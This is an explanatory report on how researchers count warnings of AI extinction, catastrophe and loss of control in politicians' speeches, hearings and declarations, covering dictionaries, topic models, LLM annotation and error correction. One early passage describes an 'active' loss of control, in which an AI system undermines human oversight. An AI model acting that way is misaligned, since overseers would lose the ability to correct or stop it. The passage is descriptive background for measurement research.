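# Measuring catastrophic-risk language in officials' statements on AI, 2022 to 2026

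## What is being measured, and why it matters

Until 2023, warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity came mostly from researchers, philosophers and advocacy groups. That year heads of government began to repeat them. On 13 September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read out a statement by AI experts on "the risk of extinction from AI". Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it too, as The Independent reported in *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). Researchers have since tried to measure how often officials use such language, which officials use it, and when. The practical question is whether an official's warning that AI could end humanity reveals anything about what the government will do.

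Von der Leyen's speech shows why the answer is not obvious. After the extinction warning, she turned to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before the experts wrote their statement. She suggested a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science, then announced a new initiative to give AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models. Her warning was therefore a poor sign of restrictions to come, since the law had been proposed before it and the new initiative would help companies develop AI.

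### The terms and where they came from

*Catastrophic-risk language* means words and passages used to say that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The oldest of these terms is *existential risk*, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in the early 2000s. *Catastrophic risk* is a looser term that includes disasters that kill very many people but from which humanity could recover.

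Speakers rarely distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential" risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers who warn of AI risk and writers who dismiss it both use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They also noted that philosophers count an unrecoverable dystopia or a permanent collapse of civilisation as existential, whereas the public argument is nearly always about extinction. A tally that counts "catastrophic" and "existential" separately may therefore record a distinction that the speakers never intended.

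The one-sentence statement that von der Leyen and Sunak quoted dates from 30 May 2023 and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Independent quotes Sunak as saying "extinction by AI" where the original has "from", so a computer search for the exact phrase would find von der Leyen's quotation but not his.

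*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The phrase was in use by 2018 but spread in 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers only models that do not exist yet. *Frontier AI*, the British government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, uses similar wording, applying the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the best of the day.

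Neither definition mentions danger, but Markus Anderljung and colleagues, also in 2023, reserved the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post for people who brief policymakers on extreme risks, pointed out that the two meanings can cover different models, since a future model could be dangerous by today's standards without being the most capable of its time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) found no agreed way to measure whether a model is "frontier". Under the capability definitions, a minister who promises money for frontier AI has said nothing about catastrophe, so the term alone should not count as catastrophic-risk language.

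Some critics object to the word "frontier" because they think it flatters AI developers. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders compared its use to talk of open land in the American West, which gave settlers and prospectors an excuse to take what they wanted. They saw AI companies claiming a similar licence over copyrighted data and liability law. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for rejecting the term. Even the forum post, whose author shares the worry about extreme risks, conceded that "frontier" suggests discovery and innovation and that people who use it may seem friendlier to industry. An official who says "frontier AI" could therefore have picked up the term from either a company's description of its own products or an advocate's warning.

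*Loss of control* is when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a passive and an active form. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active form, the system undermines oversight, either because its makers designed it to or because its behaviour has diverged from what they intended.

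An early public use of the phrase "loss of control" was in a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI training and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". By October, officials were using it too. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed it among the summit's subjects, next to misuse and societal harms. In a speech that month, Sunak spoke of humanity losing control of AI completely, but only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". The government wrote in its discussion paper that loss of control becomes catastrophic only if AI systems hold some power over things like weapons or finance, and called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a speaker has catastrophe in mind unless the surrounding sentences support that reading.

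### Whose words, in what kind of text

Official texts differ in who writes them, whom they address and what the words cost.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Main audience | What the words cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor speech | A legislator and staff | Colleagues, voters, reporters | Little, though it stays on the record |
| Question at a hearing | A legislator and staff | The witness and the cameras | Little; a question need not state a position |
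| Witness testimony | An invited expert, executive or advocate | The committee | Nothing to any official |
| Negotiated declaration | Diplomats from many governments | Other governments, the press | Every signatory must accept the wording, which seldom binds in law |
| Executive order | A president's lawyers and advisers | Government agencies | High: agencies must act on it |
| Social media post | The official or an aide | Followers, reporters | Very little; the author can delete it |

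An executive order is hard to classify because it is both language and policy action. If a study counts its words as rhetoric and its signing as action, the rhetoric will predict the action perfectly, but only because both come from the same document. A government can also publish a document without endorsing it. The British discussion paper, for example, states on its first page that it is not government policy.

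Hearings cause a different problem because their transcripts include witnesses' words as well as legislators', and a witness's words are not an official's. In late 2023 the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues invited experts, including Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, to a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* defined existential harms as those that would "annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and went through the ways an all-powerful AI might cause them. She was there to criticise apocalyptic language, which she compared to the fear that a particle accelerator would swallow the Earth, but a word count would place her among the most alarmed people in Washington. The forum's title, which includes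 "doomsday", is the only phrase in the document that came from the senators.

Officials qualify their own warnings too. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, spoke of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He then said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. A keyword search picks up only the warning, though the qualification is also part of his statement.

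### From speeches to numbers

Researchers who study such statements in bulk treat *text as data*. They count, classify or scale the words by explicit rules, using anything from a fixed word list to a trained classifier. They first define a *corpus*, the collection of texts the study covers, and that choice determines whether someone like Omaar is included.

Researchers measure, among other things, the *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that selects both the problem and the remedy. Two politicians can mention AI equally often but frame it differently. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three frames for AI. Writers on existential risk see AI as a threat to human survival and want global limits. "Accelerationists" see it as a source of abundance and don't want regulators to interfere. Critical scholars see it as already harming marginalised people and want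 power redistributed.

Another is *salience*, the amount of attention an issue gets, usually measured as its share of all speech or news. The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. Imagine a parliament that hears 10,000 speeches a year. In the first year, 10 speeches concern AI and 1 of those mentions extinction. Two years later, 200 concern AI and 10 of those mention extinction. Talk of extinction has risen tenfold as a share of all speeches, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, but has halved as a share of speeches about AI, from 10 to 5 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of parliament's time the subject takes up, while the second measures how often members mention extinction when they discuss AI.

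*Agenda-setting* is the process by which attention from one group, such as the press, puts an issue on another group's agenda. Studying salience in these terms means asking who talked about the danger first and who followed.

### Three readings of the same numbers

Suppose that catastrophic-risk language rises in a legislature and that AI bills follow some months later. At least three accounts fit.

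On the first view, warning the public commits an official to act. An official who has said that AI could kill everyone will look foolish or negligent doing nothing, and the warning also gives allies and civil servants a reason to start drafting. Oldenburg and Papyshev offer a theoretical version of this view, drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea that shared visions of a technology shape agendas, funding and regulation. If this is right, the language should come before the action. The legislators who use it most should go on to sponsor more bills than colleagues of the same party and committee, and they should keep using it after news coverage fades. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not test any of this. They read three manifestos, one for each frame and none from a government, and claim that such stories have "the potential" to enter policymaking.

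In the second account, officials talk about what is in the news, in the same words as the coverage, and stop when coverage stops. If so, their language should trail press attention by days or weeks and fade with it. Once an analyst knows how much coverage AI received, knowing how often legislators said "extinction" should not improve a prediction of what they will pass.

The third possibility, and the hardest to rule out, is a common cause. An incident or a startling new product prompts the news coverage, the speeches and the bills together. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar argument about investment. They find no evidence for critics' claim that talk of existential risk drives money into AI, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, set off the investment, which then set off the worry. In politics, a speech takes an afternoon to write and a bill takes months, so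 speeches will come first after any shock even if they have no influence on the bills. A lead-lag test, which checks whether past changes in one series help to predict later changes in another, can therefore make the speeches look like a cause of the bills. If officials who spoke of catastrophe acted after a shock and otherwise similar colleagues who lived through it did not, that would count against a common cause, because the shock alone could not explain the difference.

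Britain's record gives some support to more than one reading, depending on which actions one counts. A week after Sunak's speech, his government launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. That looks like commitment, but the same government planned the speech and the summit, so it may have been announcing what it had already decided. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and won the election. Its ministers continued to acknowledge the risk of loss of control, but the House of Lords Library recorded for the January 2026 debate that they had still not published a bill.

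### Why adopting a word is weaker evidence than adopting a policy

Much of the interest in these counts comes from a dispute over how far AI safety advocates have influenced governments. The advocates' own aims give a reason to look at words. *Statement on AI Extinction*, written by the organisers of the one-sentence statement, expressed the hope of bringing AI existential risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without losing standing. By that test, von der Leyen's quotation was a success.

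Critics cite the same quotation disapprovingly. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the catastrophic narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions", and they give her speech as their first example. They add that Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill with mandatory safety testing and legal liability for developers.

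These examples are not equally significant. Quoting a sentence required almost nothing of von der Leyen and committed her to no particular measure. Bengio's appointment let an advocate help write guidance that companies would have to take into account. SB 1047 put advocates' proposals into a bill, which gave opponents specific provisions to fight, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. An official who adopts a policy has to give up money or votes and disappoint somebody. But speakers can use a word while calling for faster development, or mention the danger only to dismiss it, and they may have picked the word up from newspapers or a company's lobbyist.

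If the Overton argument is right, words may matter even when policy doesn't follow quickly. Advocates may first have to make a subject respectable, so the policy could arrive years after the vocabulary, and a study covering only a few months would miss the connection. Officials can also drop a word while keeping the policy. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A count of the word "safety" would suggest a retreat, yet at the end of that year the institute still had one team working on how to keep AI systems under human control and another on aligning them with human intentions.

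## How catastrophic-risk language is counted

Line numbers in a transcript can make a count too low. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing on AI and China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mark Beall, a witness from the AI Policy Network, urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure "loss of control risk". Each line of the transcript ends with a number, and one line ends in the middle of his phrase, so the file reads "loss of 370 control risk". A search for "loss of control" would miss it.

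That mistake is quick to fix, but fixing most of the others requires judging what a speaker meant or which texts belong in the study.

### Choosing and cleaning the texts

Witnesses' written statements to congressional hearings can differ from what they say aloud. In his written statement, Beall (2025) was grateful for headlines about the AI race with China because they had woken people to "the existential challenge in front of us". When he spoke, he said "strategic challenge" instead. A study of written statements would therefore count a use of "existential" that a study of transcripts would not.

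Changing the source partway through a study can distort its results. Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes an example from the British Parliament in the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*. She and her colleagues began with a collection of speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and kept the 1,025 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For December 2022 to April 2024, they used the official parliamentary record and took every debate with AI in its title, which gave them 501 speeches. When they mapped the topics again, a new group of sentences about the risks of AI appeared, and Pretnar Žagar took it as a sign that Parliament had begun to address those risks.

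She may be right, since Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in that period. But part of the shift could come from the new selection rule, because people speaking in a debate about AI have more time to get to the risks than someone who mentions AI once in a list of new technologies. Applying the title rule to the earlier years as well would show how much of the shift comes from the rule.

The researcher also has to choose a unit of text, such as the speech, the question or the sentence. Pretnar Žagar's team started with whole speeches but switched to sentences, because AI was often only a passing example and the rest of the speech filled the results with unrelated words. The sentences alone lacked context, so the team had to keep going back to the full speeches to understand them.

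A single sentence is usually too short a unit for counting catastrophic-risk language. At the 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and said it showed "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army". On its own, that sentence only describes the film's plot. It reads as a warning because he said a few sentences later that the "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". A coder who read his whole statement would see the connection, but would have to give one label to a statement that also covered therapy chatbots and research grants. A reasonable compromise is to search by sentence and show the coder several sentences on either side.

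Researchers then clean the transcripts, usually by deleting calls to order, notes such as "[Video shown.]" and the chair's announcements of who speaks next. These rarely contain a search term, but counting every "you may proceed" as a speech lowers the share of speeches that mention extinction. Pretnar Žagar also had to remove courtesies such as "noble Lady", which had dominated her first chart of frequent words.

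Separating officials from witnesses mostly means matching the names in the transcript against a list of members. For the 2025 hearing, this excludes the plainest warning in the opening statements from the officials' count, because it came from Beall, a witness. He said experts feared "potential catastrophic issues" with AI systems that people might lose control of.

A careful study reports catastrophic-risk language both as a share of all speech and as a share of AI speech, and the second figure depends on what counts as AI speech. Pretnar Žagar found more than 250 British speeches mentioning AI in 2018, when the word was "almost a catchphrase" and many politicians simply included it in lists. Counting speeches with such passing mentions as AI speech would make the share that warned of catastrophe in 2018 look low, even if the people who seriously discussed AI were as worried as in other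 years.

### Where the words mislead

Before searching, the researcher needs a written definition that other people can apply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread harm, such as several million deaths or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". Coders can apply the example of deaths because they can tell whether a speaker has deaths on that scale in mind. The example of disruption would also cover a statement by John Moolenaar, chairman of the 2025 hearing, who was worried about the Chinese government and said the question was whether the future would be "shaped by freedom or digital tyranny". A codebook that counted his statement would also count most speeches about competition with China as catastrophic-risk language.

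The simplest way to find passages is with a *dictionary*, a fixed list of words and phrases that mark a text as belonging to a category. "Existential threat" is an obvious phrase to include, but it is unreliable. In the House of Lords in July 2025, Lord Black of Brentwood said that AI "poses an existential threat to independent media" (Hansard, the official record, 2025). He is deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, and he was complaining that AI companies take publishers' articles without paying. Reporters use the word loosely too. An article on a congressman's website, the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), describes a roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". The first worries it lists are that federal workers might give sensitive data to chatbots and that people might use AI to make pornographic images of others. A researcher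 who used news reports instead of transcripts would count the reporter's word as if an official had said it.

"Frontier" does not in itself refer to danger, and it also appears in the names of companies' products, hearings and organisations. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the 2025 hearing that "every frontier AI company" had underestimated how much computing power it would need. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a hearing with "Frontier Models" in its title and the head of the Frontier Model Forum among its witnesses. A dictionary that included "frontier" would score that hearing for catastrophic-risk language on its title and witness list alone.

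Searching for "control" raises a different problem, because the word also appears in statements about other things governments try to control. "Export control" or "export controls" appears at least a dozen times in the 2025 transcript. Clark said "you have no ability to control it" about computing power that reaches China. A minister could also warn of a loss of control over the chip market. Restricting the search to the exact phrase "loss of control" removes most of these, but it also misses Beall's remark about systems that human beings "may lose control of" and Krishnamoorthi's reference to an army that had "broken loose from human control". Transcription errors can also cause a search to miss relevant words. The court reporter twice typed "fret" where Clark evidently said "threat".

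Some matches mention catastrophic risk only to reject it, as when an official says "this is not an existential risk." Such a passage belongs in a measure of how much officials discuss the danger, but not in a measure of how many believe in it. Quotations can also express either agreement or disagreement. Krishnamoorthi displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker" before releasing human-level AI, and he quoted it because he shared the worry. Another member might quote it to mock the scientist. It therefore helps to use one label for whether a passage concerns catastrophe and another for whether the speaker asserts the risk, denies it or merely reports it.

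Some passages are ambiguous even on a careful reading. In the debate that Lord Black opened, Lord Stirrup said that AI was developing extremely fast and that "action to keep it under some sort of control has to be taken rapidly". He could have been referring to machines escaping human direction or only to copyright.

Researchers can revise a dictionary by adding phrases and exclusions. Adding "human control" would catch Krishnamoorthi's sentence, but it would also flag many speeches about who should approve an air strike. Researchers measure this trade-off with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and *recall*, the share of texts in the category that the search flags. A longer list of terms usually raises recall and lowers precision.

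### Letting software find the topics

Topic models do not need a dictionary. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the software estimates which words go with each topic and how much of each document belongs to each topic. The researcher then reads the most typical words in each topic and names it, for example "health care" or "defence".

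This method works well for finding out what a large collection contains, but badly for counting something rare and specific. The software groups words that often appear together, so a speech warning of extinction and a speech ridiculing the idea will probably land in the same topic. If only one speech in a hundred mentions extinction, those speeches are unlikely to get their own topic. Pretnar Žagar used a related technique that groups similar sentences, and she fixed the number of groups at four because text seldom divides into clear groups. Groups that broad would put extinction together with biased hiring software. She also drew a network of words that occur near "AI", but it produced what she called a "hairball" and she learned little from it. She learned more by comparing each year's vocabulary with that of the whole period.

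*Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013) argues that automated methods make it affordable to study huge collections of political texts, but warns that they are "no substitute for careful thought". In practice, somebody has to read a sample of the texts and check that the categories mean what the researcher thinks they mean.

### Labels from people and from language models

Most recent studies use a two-stage method. They first search for passages with a broad dictionary, and then people or a language model read the results and remove false matches. The dictionary is deliberately broad because the second stage cannot recover passages that the search missed.

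At least two human coders use a written codebook to label the same passages separately, without knowing the speaker's party, the date or the researcher's hypothesis. Otherwise, a coder who knows that a senator campaigns on AI safety may label "some sort of control" as catastrophic-risk language because of who said it.

Simple agreement between coders is a poor test of reliability when a category is rare. Two coders who each label 1 per cent of passages as catastrophic at random will still agree on about 98 per cent of passages, because both almost always answer no. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. If two coders with the same 1 per cent labelling rate agreed on 99 per cent of passages,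 kappa would be only about 0.5.

*LLM annotation* means having a large language model (LLM) label texts according to written coding instructions, and checking its labels against human ones. For example, the model might be told to answer yes if the speaker asserts that AI could cause mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and no if the threat is to an industry or a country's lead. A model can apply such a rule to a hundred thousand passages in many languages. Unlike a keyword dictionary, it can also account for negation and quotation.

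How closely a model's classifications match a human coder's depends on the task. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) hid speakers' parties from the model. Its kappa against their main human coder was 0.947 for whether a speech concerned AI and work, but 0.679 on a set chosen to be difficult. Catastrophic-risk language probably includes more difficult cases, because classifying it depends heavily on the speaker's stance and on what exactly is under threat.

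Frames are even harder to count. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, Kubli (2025) tried to find them in 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned AI, a total of 19,538 sentences. He used LLaMA 3, which anyone can download. The model first identified sentences that contained a frame and summarised them. It then generated 83 possible frames from batches of summaries, and human reviewers cut these to eleven, including "AI Benefits", "AI Risks", "AI Concerns" and "No Frame". Finally, the model rated how well each sentence fitted each frame and picked the best.

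Two research assistants coded 1,250 of the sentences for comparison. They agreed fairly well on whether a frame was present (0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) and less well on which frame it was (0.60). The model did very well at detecting whether a frame was present, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.78. When it had to choose the frame, its recall was 0.74 but its precision was only 0.40. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Kubli tested it only on the 996 sentences where his coders agreed, leaving out those that people had found hard.

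He also reports an F1 score of 0.73 for choosing the frame. *F1* combines precision and recall into one figure by dividing twice their product by their sum. A precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.74 would give 0.52, so he presumably averaged over the eleven frames in a different way. The 0.73 alone gives a much better impression of the method than the precision does. None of the eleven frames separates extinction from other dangers, so a sentence about rogue superintelligence and one about discrimination could both count as "AI Risks".

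The wording of the instructions also matters. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that when people ask commercial models to score AI legislation, the scores vary with the prompt and the model, and users rarely see the value judgements behind them. They recommend scoring against a published rubric, which lets others dispute the judgements but doesn't make them neutral.

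### From flagged passages to a true count

With estimates of precision and recall, a researcher can correct the raw count:

true count = flagged count × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged count by precision removes the false matches. Dividing by recall adds back the passages that the search missed.

The number of passages a search flags can rise while the number of real warnings stays the same. In an invented example, a search flags 200 passages in one year, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. So 120 of the flagged passages are real warnings, and since these are half of all the real warnings, the true total is 240. A year later the search flags 300 passages, 50 per cent more, and recall is still 0.5, but precision has dropped to 0.4. Again 120 are real, so the true total is still 240.

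Precision could easily fall if trade unions and newspapers start calling AI an existential threat to jobs, because legislators will repeat the phrase and the dictionary will match it. A study that checked its dictionary against speeches from 2023 and applied it unchanged to 2026 would then report a false surge of alarm about extinction. Researchers have to measure precision and recall again for each period, and for each party or country they compare.

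Another problem is that false positives can outnumber correct flags when a category is rare. If 100 of 10,000 speeches contain catastrophic-risk language, a classifier that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will produce 495 false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk language | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other speech | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
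| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels about 95 per cent of the 10,000 speeches correctly, but only 90 of the 585 it flags are real cases, a precision of about 15 per cent. Because only 100 of the speeches are real cases, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. Low precision is the main reason for searching in two stages. If a broad dictionary first cut the 10,000 speeches to 1,000 without losing any real cases, the same classifier would wrongly flag 45 speeches instead of 495, and precision would rise to 67 per cent.

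Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires finding the speeches the classifier missed, whereas precision can be estimated by reading a sample of the flagged ones. In the table, the classifier missed 10 speeches among 9,415, so a random sample of 500 would contain an average of about 0.5 missed speeches. A better plan is to sample heavily where misses are likely, such as among speeches that mention both AI and danger, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

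The corrected figure is also uncertain. If the precision of 0.6 came from reading 50 passages, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74. The first year's 240 warnings could then be as few as 185 or as many as 295, even if recall were known exactly. Monthly counts are even less reliable. At 240 warnings a year, the average month has 20, but chance alone could produce anywhere from roughly 11 to 29. The real swings would be larger, because warnings tend to cluster around debates and hearings on the subject. A monthly chart can therefore show several apparent peaks without any change in what officials think.

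### When the labels go into a regression

Researchers usually want to know more than the number of warnings, such as whether one party issues more of them than another or whether legislators who warn go on to sponsor bills. To find out, they use the labels in a regression, which estimates how one variable varies with another. Labeling errors that have little effect on the total can seriously distort this estimate if they are more common in one group.

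*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used a simulation to show that a more accurate annotator can produce a worse estimate. It simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom took a drug that raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0, and three annotators who read the patients' notes. The first annotator was right 85 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random. Its labels gave an estimated effect of 0.62, the closest of the three to the true value. The second was right 93.6 per cent of the time but tended to overlook side effects in patients who had taken the drug, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The third was right 93.8 per cent of the time but overlooked side effects mainly in patients who had not taken the drug, which raised the estimate to 1.43.

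The same problem could arise with legislators instead of patients. Suppose a model detects a warning phrased in the vocabulary of AI researchers but misses the same warning in religious or military language. If one party prefers that language, the model will make the party look complacent, even if the model's overall score is high.

Yang and Wang also repeated a published study of Russian state television, which had found that the news credits officials with good economic results. They varied only the model that did the labelling. Some models' labels reproduced the finding, but other models' labels suggested the opposite, that the news more often blames officials for bad results.

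Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how common such reversals and other errors are. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology and frames with some set-ups. A model's accuracy accounted for only 8 per cent of the explained variation in risk, so newer, more capable models should help, but probably not by much. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

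In most of the errors, the labels hid a real effect. A study that finds no link between legislators' catastrophic-risk language and their actions may therefore have missed one because its labels were noisy.

Several methods use a set of human labels to correct the machine's. Egami and colleagues proposed one, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). People label a random sample of documents, and the researcher must know each document's chance of selection. For each labeled document, the method subtracts the machine's prediction from the human label, divides the result by the chance of selection, and adds that to the prediction. If one document in ten is sampled, each error found in the sample counts ten times, to account for errors in the documents nobody labeled. A speech that the machine scored 1 and a person scored 0 therefore gets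 a corrected value of minus 9. That value makes no sense for a single speech, but over thousands of speeches the errors cancel and the regression is no longer biased.

Correcting for errors in machine labels makes estimates less certain. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected rate but could raise the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels gave a false-discovery rate of about 10 per cent, against 30 to 40 per cent for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. Researchers may be able to recover some of the lost precision by keeping the model's probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that a passage is a warning, instead of rounding them to yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this gives more efficient estimates.

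### Who wrote the words

These counts assume that an official's words are evidence about the official, but staff have always written many speeches. In Canada, the parliamentary reporter Dale Smith (2026) complains in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that members rely on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants. A member who reads out a warning has still put it on the record, but if thirty members read out the same line, a count will show thirty warnings even though a single office decided to issue it. Grouping near-identical passages and reporting the number of different speakers alongside the number of passages helps show when this has happened.

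AI now writes some political speeches. The Economist ran parliamentary speech through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and estimated that about one word in ten in British parliamentary debates came from drafts made with AI help, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). The figure for the Canadian House of Commons was as much as 20 per cent (Ritchie and Baxter, *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, 2026).

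Smith wondered whether the detector was misclassifying formulaic speeches as machine-written. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested this in the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, by pairing 300 extracts from after the release of ChatGPT with 300 from before it, matched for length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts and 43 of the later ones, including prepared answers by ministers. If it often misclassified formulaic political prose as AI-written, it should have flagged some of the earlier extracts. Among the later extracts, the flagged share rose from 1 per cent in 2024–25 to 27 per cent after the 2026 election.

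Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* gives the most detailed figures on AI-written text for the United States. Decker ran the whole Congressional Record for the last two Congresses, along with the text of every bill, through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Over the most recent three months, it classified 25 per cent of documents in the Record as AI-generated. AI had largely written about 3 per cent of floor speeches but 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", the section where members submit tributes, articles and comments without having to deliver them aloud. Including documents written with partial AI help nearly doubled the apparent use. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the machine-written text by limiting the corpus to floor speeches.

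Decker then asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to score the texts for ideology. After he controlled for each member's politics, AI-written texts were still more socially progressive than others, by 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. He found no such effect in substantive legislation. He doubts that AI is changing anyone's views, and suspects that the models have a house style and that members use AI for particular kinds of text. He had also reported that staff carry the habit of using AI from office to office, but withdrew this after finding an error in his statistics.

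His scores cover economic and social policy, spending, federal power and partisanship, so they don't show whether AI drafts contain more or less catastrophic-risk language. The concern is still reasonable, because if a model's default style can shift the apparent politics of a text by that much, it could also add a stock sentence about "profound risks" or tone down a blunt one about extinction. The count would then change when offices switched software. A researcher can test for this by removing the passages that a detector flags as AI-written and checking whether the trend remains.

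## Counts from parliaments and congressional hearings

The researchers who assembled the largest collections of legislative speech about AI counted mentions of AI or coded what politicians expect it to do to jobs, but they did not count warnings of catastrophe. Their results still help by showing how much speech about AI could contain such warnings and which politicians tend to describe AI as a threat.

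### How often legislatures discuss AI

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States. To keep the speeches comparable, they used only plenary debates from the lower or only chamber and dropped procedural remarks. They searched the speeches with a multilingual dictionary of terms for AI, automation and related technologies, which returned 19,411 candidates, about 1.3 per cent of the total. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify the 5,317 that connected the technology to work, and checked its labels against 728 that people had assigned.

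Candidate speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. These shares come from the dictionary stage, so they include some speeches about automation that have little to do with AI. The data for 2026 end in April.

Much of the growth came from speeches about jobs. The share of candidate speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two sets of shares shows that speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches, three-fifths of the total increase. AI speeches on all other subjects, including any about catastrophe, grew more slowly, from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent. The rise in AI talk is therefore poor evidence that legislators are more worried about extinction.

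The same numbers imply a low base rate for a study of catastrophic-risk language. If 5 per cent of the 19,411 candidate speeches warned of catastrophe, there would be about 970 such speeches, or fewer than one per parliament per month. That would be enough to compare years or groups of parties, but too few to tell whether warnings in one country's parliament rose in the month after a news story.

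An older series goes back to 2016 but gives less detail about each debate. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), searched the websites of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It found 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3 per cent. Spain had the most in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123.

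A "mention" in this series is a legislative session in which the phrase occurs at least once. A session with a long debate on AI safety therefore counts the same as one in which a minister only names AI in a list of new technologies. Legislatures that sit more often can score higher, and the count can hardly rise where AI already comes up at nearly every sitting. For China, the researchers had only one document a year to search, the premier's report on the work of the government.

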